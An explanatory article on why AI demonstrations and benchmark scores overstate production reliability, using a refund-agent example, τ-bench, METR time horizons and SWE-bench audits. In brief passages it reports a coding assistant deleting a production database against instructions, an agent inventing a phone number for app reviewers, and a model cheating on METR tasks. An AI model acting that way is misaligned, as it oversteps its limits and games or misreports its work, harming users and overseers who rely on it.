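# The Gap Between AI Demonstrations and Production Use, and the Lag of Evidence Behind AI Policy

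## What is the difference between an AI demonstration and an AI system in production?

An AI demonstration shows an AI system under conditions that its presenters or testers choose. A system is in production when people routinely depend on its results and nobody has selected the inputs in advance. Public discussion of AI relies heavily on demonstrations and test scores, but most of the benefits and harms arise in production. A system may do worse in daily use than its test results suggested, or it may be able to do something that the test missed.

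The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which generate text and computer code, and agents, which are language models that complete tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools. An agent can therefore take wrong actions as well as produce wrong text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database against its instructions, and a New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice.

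### One refund agent in four settings

Suppose an online shop wants an agent that reads a customer's refund request, finds the order, checks it against the returns policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to an employee. The shop first sees the agent in a sales demonstration, then looks up its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Next it runs a pilot, a limited trial with real customers, and finally it puts the agent into production. The language model may be the same throughout, but nearly everything around it changes.

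| | Demonstration | Benchmark | Pilot | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the requests | The vendor | The benchmark's designers | Customers, within limits that the shop sets | Any customer |
| Which runs count | The best one | A fixed number per task, usually as an average | Every conversation in the trial | Every conversation, indefinitely |
| Who corrects errors | The presenter, who can start again | Nobody | An employee who approves each refund | Nobody, until a customer or an auditor notices |
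| Surrounding software | A prepared copy | Frozen | The shop's real systems, for a few weeks | Real systems that engineers keep changing |
| Cost of a failure | Embarrassment | A lower score | Staff time and some annoyed customers | Money, customers, perhaps a lawsuit |

Many shops would keep an employee's approval for large refunds even in production, so the last column is the harsher case.

Suppose the vendor picks a damaged kettle, bought last week, with the receipt attached, and the agent refunds it in front of the audience. This is evidence of capability, meaning what a system can do at least some of the time. Such evidence can be useful. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the job of building a simple iPhone app and getting it through Apple's review into the App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable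 human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. The researchers treat the result as an early warning that app stores may soon face automated submissions in bulk, but they concede that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They also found in the logs that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A shop would want to know about such behaviour, but an audience looking at the finished app would not see it.

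The shop also needs reliability, which covers how consistently and predictably a system does a task and how bad its failures are. Rabanser and colleagues divide it into four parts. For refunds, the agent should give the same answer when the same request comes in twice (consistency), and whether the customer writes "please refund me" or "I want my money back" (robustness). Its stated confidence should fall when it is likely to be wrong, so that an employee can step in (predictability), and its errors should stay small (safety). Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen a good deal and reliability only a little. Reliability improved moderately on a customer-service benchmark and barely on a benchmark of general assistant tasks.

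### What a benchmark score measures

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on tasks similar to the refund example. It has a fictional shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 115 tasks in which an agent cancels, changes, returns or exchanges orders. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer is a woman in debt who says very little and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the shop's database matches the single correct final state and that the agent told the customer the right amounts.

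To make that scoring possible, the designers simplified the shop and rewrote each customer's instructions until only one outcome could be correct. This makes marking quick and objective, but it excludes customers who have not made up their minds and cases the policy does not settle. The marking can also be generous. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent may breach the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still get full marks.

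A test has construct validity if it measures the quality that its makers or users claim it measures. A τ-bench score measures whether an agent leaves a small database in the right state. The claim that it also measures skill at customer service needs its own support. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a newer test with written policies and simulated customers, has 132 customer-service cases, including 12 in which the customer misremembers a fact and 10 in which the agent must verify an identity before acting. *PersonaChatBench* states that its scores describe those cases and "not customer service in general".

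Many benchmarks lack such care. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading research conferences, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. Of these articles, 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure. The 29 expert reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a buyer who sees one refund agent two points ahead of another often cannot tell whether the lead is due to chance. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

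These figures describe research practices and do not show how much any particular score misleads. A benchmark for a contested quality can still be good if its makers state which meaning they intend. The coding also involved judgement, and agreement was only moderate when second reviewers went through 46 of the articles. The search covered conference papers up to 2024, so it left out tests that companies built and published without peer review.

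*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks, since two tests of the same property should rank models in much the same order. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks with different capability labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often agreed about as well as benchmarks that shared a label. One widely used accuracy score for social bias tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests, and it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Weak agreement does not prove that either test is wrong, since "safety" may cover several distinct things, each worth measuring. But a shop or a regulator who reads only the label cannot tell which of them the test measured.

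As Kapoor and colleagues argue, a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, and test questions leak into training data. Training can therefore raise a refund agent's score faster than it improves the agent's skill with requests unlike those in the test.

### From simulated customers to real ones

Transfer is the extent to which a test result also holds in production. One common obstacle is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in production. For the refund agent, the most obvious shift comes when real customers replace the simulated ones.

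Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the τ-bench retail tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It succeeded with the American participants 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with simulated customers. It succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs. The simulation had therefore understated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

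Part of that pattern is probably noise. The researchers used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to supply the simulated score, and an agent that solves a task one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs. Noise is a less likely explanation for the differences in behavior between simulated and real customers. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns and real people in 19.9%. The customer caused 62.2% of the failures in conversations with real people and 40.0% of those in simulated conversations. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a gap that a test with one kind of simulated customer cannot reveal.

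Those participants were still following a script, whereas customers in a pilot bring their own problems and their own money. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank took card-support agents from simulation to live trials in Brazil. Real customers used 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of conversations, against 22.4% for simulated customers. Even so, the simulation correctly identified the best and worst of four versions that Nubank had already deployed, though it swapped the middle two. Nubank then used simulation to refine a successor. In a live comparison with the old agent, the successor raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points.

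A test with unrealistic inputs can evidently still help a company choose between versions, but how much it helped here is less clear. Four versions make a small sample, the live trial did not include an agent that engineers had improved without the simulator, and two of the co-authors work for the company that sells the simulator. The simulation also replaced the bank's internal systems with invented responses, so it did not test delays, lasting changes to records or other side effects, including the actual payment of refunds.

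Once the shop moves from pilot to production, the surrounding software also changes as engineers migrate databases, rename fields and update tools. Rabanser and colleagues imitated some of this by altering data formats and making tools fail at random. Most models coped well, but rewording the instructions caused more trouble. These tests cover only part of what happens in a working company, so the researchers recommend repeating tests over time.

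Removing the employee who approves refunds probably matters more. An agent that is right nine times in ten may be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when it issues refunds on its own. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model that Rabanser and colleagues tested, although the newest models broke the rules much less often and most violations were not severe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. An average success rate counts a missing order number the same as a large refund to the wrong person.

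### Tests that score a system too low

Errors in a test can also hide ability. An earlier audit of τ-bench found mistakes, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose significantly across the board. An agent may also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a limit on how many requests it can send or a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. If the testers give the refund agent an account that cannot open order records, it will score zero because of the account, however well it can handle refunds. Weak tools can have a similar but milder effect, since the software that connects a model to its tools can change the result.

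Computing time is another cause. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, let models use far more computing time than published tests usually allow. They raised the limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from a typical 64,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process) to 5 million. Scores on that test, and on others in mathematics, computer tasks and cybersecurity, kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models reached higher scores at the high limits, so a test with a low fixed limit can understate each new generation by more than the last.

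These higher scores also need careful interpretation, because McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and, in one version of the experiment, told them whether each answer was correct. A refund agent gets neither repeated tries nor this feedback before its first payment goes to the customer. Those conditions are useful for estimating what a well-funded attacker could get out of a model, but the shop needs a test with the budget and tools it will actually use.

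### Rules that rely on tests

Governments face the same choice of conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that companies and governments partly rely on evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release fail to predict performance or risk in real use. Public institutions are building on such tests. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, 11 jurisdictions have followed the UK and the US in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. In June 2026 a US executive order created a voluntary framework for government testing of advanced models. The OECD site's article calls for testing throughout a system's life, since controlled conditions differ from real ones.

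A regulator that relies on tests before release will miss whatever those tests miss. If a law required refund agents to reach a certain τ-bench score before release, an agent that returned goods without asking the customer to confirm could qualify, because the scoring doesn't check for confirmation. A competent agent could be kept off the market because of an error in the answer key. The regulator couldn't detect either mistake from the scores alone.

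## How can a system that usually succeeds still be unreliable?

The vendor of the refund agent needs only one good run for a demonstration, but the shop needs a good run for every customer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so a vendor who films five attempts has about a 97% chance of recording at least one success. The chance that all five succeed, which is what the shop needs, is also about 3%.

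Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer runs an existing set of tests on five versions of a program. For refunds, the shop should ask for pass^k, because the system gets only one attempt at each customer's request.

The same multiplication applies within a single task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. It will complete the task 0.99^100 of the time, or about 37%. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it about 90% of the time. A short demonstration would rarely reveal the difference between the two agents. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task, and both assumptions often fail for real agents.

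### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose all ten refunds in the shop's pilot go right. An agent that fails 26% of the time would still complete ten refunds without a failure about 5% of the time (0.74^10), so this result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. For larger samples with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of trials. The limit is 3% after 100 refunds and 0.1% after 3,000. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

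Even these limits hold only if later customers resemble the pilot's and the agent doesn't change. Strictly speaking, the count has to start again with every new version of the model.

For rare disasters, the rule requires more trials than anyone can run. Rabanser and colleagues, whose study of agent reliability draws on safety engineering, cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To support that figure from flight records alone, an aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a catastrophic error. Aviation regulators therefore also require flight-critical software to give the same output for the same input, and they specify the conditions in which equipment must work. Language models come with no such guarantee. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a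 stated period under stated conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues concede that this definition does not yet fit agents. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, and nobody can list in advance the requests it will receive.

### Two agents that both average 80%

An average success rate over many tasks doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Imagine two refund agents that both succeed 80% of the time when tested on the same ten kinds of request. The steady agent always handles eight kinds correctly and always fails the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every request.

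| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Outcome consistency, in the last row, is one of Rabanser and colleagues' measures. It is the average of (2p − 1)^2 over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It equals 1 when every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds in exactly half of its runs.

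The shop can work around the steady agent's failures by finding the two kinds of request the agent cannot handle and sending them to an employee. The erratic agent may fail on any request, and a customer who complains may see the same request succeed on the second try. Yet the erratic agent would look better if a vendor reported pass@5.

Real agents fall between the two. The evaluation organisation METR runs each agent six times on each of its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run of a mixed task had an independent 50% chance of success, pass@5 would be about 66% and pass^5 about 34%. The independent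 calculation for an agent that succeeds half the time gave 97% and 3%, so it exaggerates both how much retrying helps and how much the success rate falls when every run must succeed. Six runs are too few to show that an agent always succeeds on a task, though, because an agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all six more than half the time.

### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested the 15 models on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors and on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times. Where a provider allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

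For the runs under altered conditions, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, and a fault injector made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious each breach was.

The resulting twelve metrics fall under the study's four headings of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

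| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Same result on repeated runs | Low for all models |
| Action mix | Same kinds of action across runs | Clearly higher than action order |
| Action order | Same sequence of actions across runs | Lower: agents vary their plans |
| Resource consistency | Similar cost and time across runs | Large swings, especially on GAIA |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy when tools fail | Near the maximum for most models |
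| Environment robustness | Accuracy when data formats change | Near the maximum for most models |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy when the request is reworded | Varies widely; newest models modestly better |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | Improved noticeably |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence on tasks that succeed | Better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
| Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | Serves as the overall predictability score |
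| Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken | Much better in recent models |
| Harm severity | How mild the breaches are | Mostly low to moderate harm |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score highly.

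An agent that reports 70% confidence on every refund, and is right on 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which refunds an employee should check. For that, the agent also needs discrimination, which is the ability to tell its successes from its failures. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse at this than earlier ones, even though their calibration had improved.

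Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Another possible reason is the formula used to score consistency. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect consistency score on it, while a better model that solves the task only some of the time scores lower. Some of the flat trend in consistency may therefore reflect models that have begun to solve harder tasks but can't yet do so every time.

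Five runs per task is also a small sample for this measure. The erratic agent's true score is 0.36, but with five runs per task it would average 0.49, because a few results can match by chance. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0. The low scores in the study therefore probably overstate the models' consistency slightly. The scores to quote are those in the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, because an earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency.

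The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might have produced a different reliability profile. The study used a language model to judge safety, and that model can be wrong. The models ran with randomness turned off, which may overstate how reliable agents are in normal use. Consistency also isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool, for example, should produce different ideas each time.

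### Time horizons

Neither benchmark in the Princeton study shows how reliability falls as tasks get longer. METR designed its time horizon metric to measure this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which the agent usually does in much less time. Because the professionals come to each task without background,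 METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. It also found that public models reach 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

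METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more robust than its estimate of any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the time humans take on each task, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, declined to take literally the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because there were few long tasks, the human times for many of them were guesses, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

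Cheating can distort the figures even more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that compiles METR's results, METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A shop would surely count a refund completed with a forged approval as a failure.

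### From 50% to 99%

A 50% success rate is far too low for most unsupervised work, so the horizons at 80% and 99% matter more to a buyer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to calculate them. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a human. The agent's success rate then decays exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. If that horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h).

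With h at 27 hours, an agent completes half of all 27-hour tasks. The model implies that it would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 8.7 hours or less, and 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

The results in METR's data are even less favourable. The table compares them with Ord's model for six systems released between November 2025 and April 2026, using figures Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026. The fourth column comes from a variant of the model described below.

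| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon if the failure rate declines (k = 0.6) | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 44 min | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 54 min | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 109 min | 70 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 58 min | 90 min |
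| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 52 min | 54 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 336 min | 158 min | about 186 min |

Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, overestimates the 80% horizon for all six AI models. The uncertainty on each one is wide, so the main evidence against a constant rate is that all six errors are in the same direction. Ord's model puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but on METR's curves it is roughly between a tenth and a quarter. If the newest AI models stay within METR's range, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of between 2.6 and 6.3 hours.

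Ord has since given up the constant failure rate and, in the February 2026 note *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton for the change. Hamilton added one number, k, so that the chance of completing a task becomes 0.5^((t/h)^k). The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task proceeds when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. That value gives the fourth column of the table, which is much closer to METR's figures. The match doesn't independently confirm the curve, because Hamilton fitted it to METR's data.

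The failure rate may fall because an agent makes its worst mistakes early, when it chooses an approach, and has less to get wrong afterwards. But it would also fall if some tasks were harder than others, even if the agent never became less likely to fail as it worked on a task. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of its long tasks, and a 5% chance on the other half. In the first hour it fails on about 28% of the tasks. By the third hour it has already failed on most of the hard ones, so it fails on only about 15% of those that remain. GPT-5 always solved a third of its tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that such differences between tasks explain at least part of the decline.

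The 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For a 27-hour horizon, Hamilton's curve with k at 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 84 seconds, compared with 23 minutes under the constant rate. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, Ord reports, gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve as more plausible in principle, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

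METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. In that range, a slightly higher required success rate could cut an agent's horizon from half an hour to a couple of minutes. Nobody can yet say with any precision how long a task can be before an agent is no longer 99% reliable.

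### Will more capable agents simply become reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that progress in capability is unlikely to make separate tests of reliability redundant. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they say current agents are far from that on realistic benchmarks and will probably stay so, because researchers write harder tests as scores rise. Below 100%, two agents can have equal accuracy even if one is steady and the other erratic.

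This is a good answer for work at the limit of an agent's ability, but it is weaker for a fixed task, such as refunding a kettle, which doesn't get harder when models improve. If a task takes a person one hour, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes it half the time. An agent with a 27-hour horizon completes it 97.5% of the time if the failure rate is constant, and 91% of the time if k is 0.6. The more capable agent is far more reliable on either curve, although one failure in 11 would still be too many for a shop that pays refunds without checking them.

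METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon. If so, and if the 80% horizon stays about six times shorter, it will reach 27 hours about nine months after the 50% horizon did. The 99% horizon would take nearly two years if the failure rate is constant and about three years if k is 0.6. These extrapolations of a very steep trend may well be wrong, but they show why a buyer who rejected an agent after testing it a year ago should test again.

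Trends on METR's tasks may also carry over poorly to messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. It estimates that the 80% horizon for that work is only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, against 26.7 hours in one widely used extrapolation. The extrapolation is not a METR measurement and far exceeds every 80% horizon in the table above, so the ratio of more than 100 reflects the extrapolation as much as the agents. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If more than a fifth of the requests in some workplace were impossible or hopelessly vague, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Even so, 12 minutes is far below the several hours that METR's curves would suggest for the newest models.

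### When errors do not simply multiply

In Ord's original model, a 27-hour horizon means that the agent fails about once in every 2,300 minutes of human work. Agents probably make many more mistakes than that but fix most of them before the end, as a programmer does by running the code, reading the error message and correcting the line. The failures in Ord's model are only the mistakes that go uncorrected and ruin the result.

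An agent is more likely to finish a long task if it can correct its own errors. In the earlier example of a 100-step task with a 1% chance of error at each step, suppose that the agent catches and corrects nine errors out of ten. The chance that any given step ruins the task falls to one in a thousand, and the chance of completing the task rises from 37% to 90%. This helps explain why agents now finish tasks that would be almost impossible if a single error at any step ruined them.

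*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested recovery directly by making tools time out, refuse requests or return incomplete data during simulated bookings, support cases and shop orders. A simple agent, which alternated between reasoning and action, recovered from 38 of 47 faults, using about one extra tool call per recovery. A more elaborate agent, which also wrote reflections on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52. The study used only 20 tasks, two runs per setting and models that are now old, and the difference between the two agents could easily be chance. But both agents recovered from most faults, and a calculation that assumes independent errors and no repair would count those faults as failed tasks.

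Retrying a whole task can also help if something can reliably tell good results from bad ones. With a perfect checker and up to three attempts, the erratic agent from the earlier table would succeed 99.2% of the time. The steady agent would stay at 80% because it would fail the same two tasks each time. Inconsistency is therefore a smaller problem in software, where tests can often check the result, than in work where nobody can judge the result quickly. Having an agent check its own work is less reliable, because a model that misread the returns policy the first time may misread it again. The GAIA results also suggest that agents often cannot tell their failures from their successes on open-ended tasks.

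One error can also lead to others, which makes long tasks harder than the multiplication suggests. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in long conversations in 2023 stuck to false claims after users corrected it and sometimes turned hostile. Microsoft responded by capping the length of conversations, much as firms now limit the number of steps an agent may take. When several agents work together, a fact invented by one can become the basis for the work of all the others.

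To repair a mistake, an agent must also be able to undo it. It can rewrite a faulty line of code, but money refunded to the wrong person may be gone by the time anyone checks. A shop can make such mistakes easier to correct by having the agent prepare refunds and holding each payment for an hour while a separate program checks the amount and recipient against the original order.

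## How well do scores on software tests predict useful software work?

Engineers can check an agent's code by running it, so software should be one of the easiest fields for measuring what AI can do. For a year and a half, AI companies relied heavily on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024.

Each task comes from one of 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A user reported a problem on GitHub, the website that hosts them, and a programmer responded with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the official version, then accepted, or "merged", the request. The agent receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

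The agent never sees the tests that grade its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. Others pass on the old code and should keep passing, so they catch a fix that breaks something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

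In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To learn whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

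The most common fault was a test that required a detail the agent could not have known. In one task, a user had asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the user's request, so a working fix with a differently named function fails. Other tasks had tests for behavior that the task description left out. One original pull request fixed three bugs, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three.

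The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, barely more than the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about six points to the model's score. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the report for at least some tasks.

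A score of 80% might therefore come from an agent that can solve nearly every fair task, or from a weaker one that remembers some of the answers. OpenAI had a competing interest, since Anthropic's models had led this benchmark for most of its history, but OpenAI's examples of faulty tests and memorised fixes are specific enough for others to check. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient.

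OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. Models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. This time the reviewers did find lenient tests. Engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

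### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even a good set of tests checks only whether the code works. A maintainer also cares whether the change follows the project's conventions and whether other people can read it. METR (2026) hired four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 AI-written changes as they would any pull request. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

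The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. METR took this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated score. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

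The adjustment is based on only 47 human fixes, so the true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%. On METR's averages, a rate of 54% would shrink the gap to about 16 points and a rate of 80% would widen it to about 29, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

Maintainers rejected some changes for style. They rejected others for the more serious reason that the code did not solve the problem or broke other code, even though it had passed every test. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers found more changes acceptable from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. The later gains from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker.

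METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises after getting comments from the maintainer. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the automated tests and found a wrongly rejected fix on only one of 27 tasks. That is fewer than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but 27 tasks is a small sample, and OpenAI had selected tasks that looked suspicious.

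The gap may have been widening, because acceptance improved about ten points a year more slowly than the automated score. But that trend largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so the 24-point gap is a poor guide to how today's agents would perform.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's judgement into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the developer lists criteria and marks some as blocking, meaning that a change must meet them to be merged. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, while one that meets them all gets a weighted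 score based on the whole list.

Some of the grading methods address the faults OpenAI found. When an agent picks its own function names, a language model can adapt the tests to them, so a good fix doesn't have to fail over a harmless difference in naming, such as `get_annotation`. The graders also run the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there don't detect the bug.

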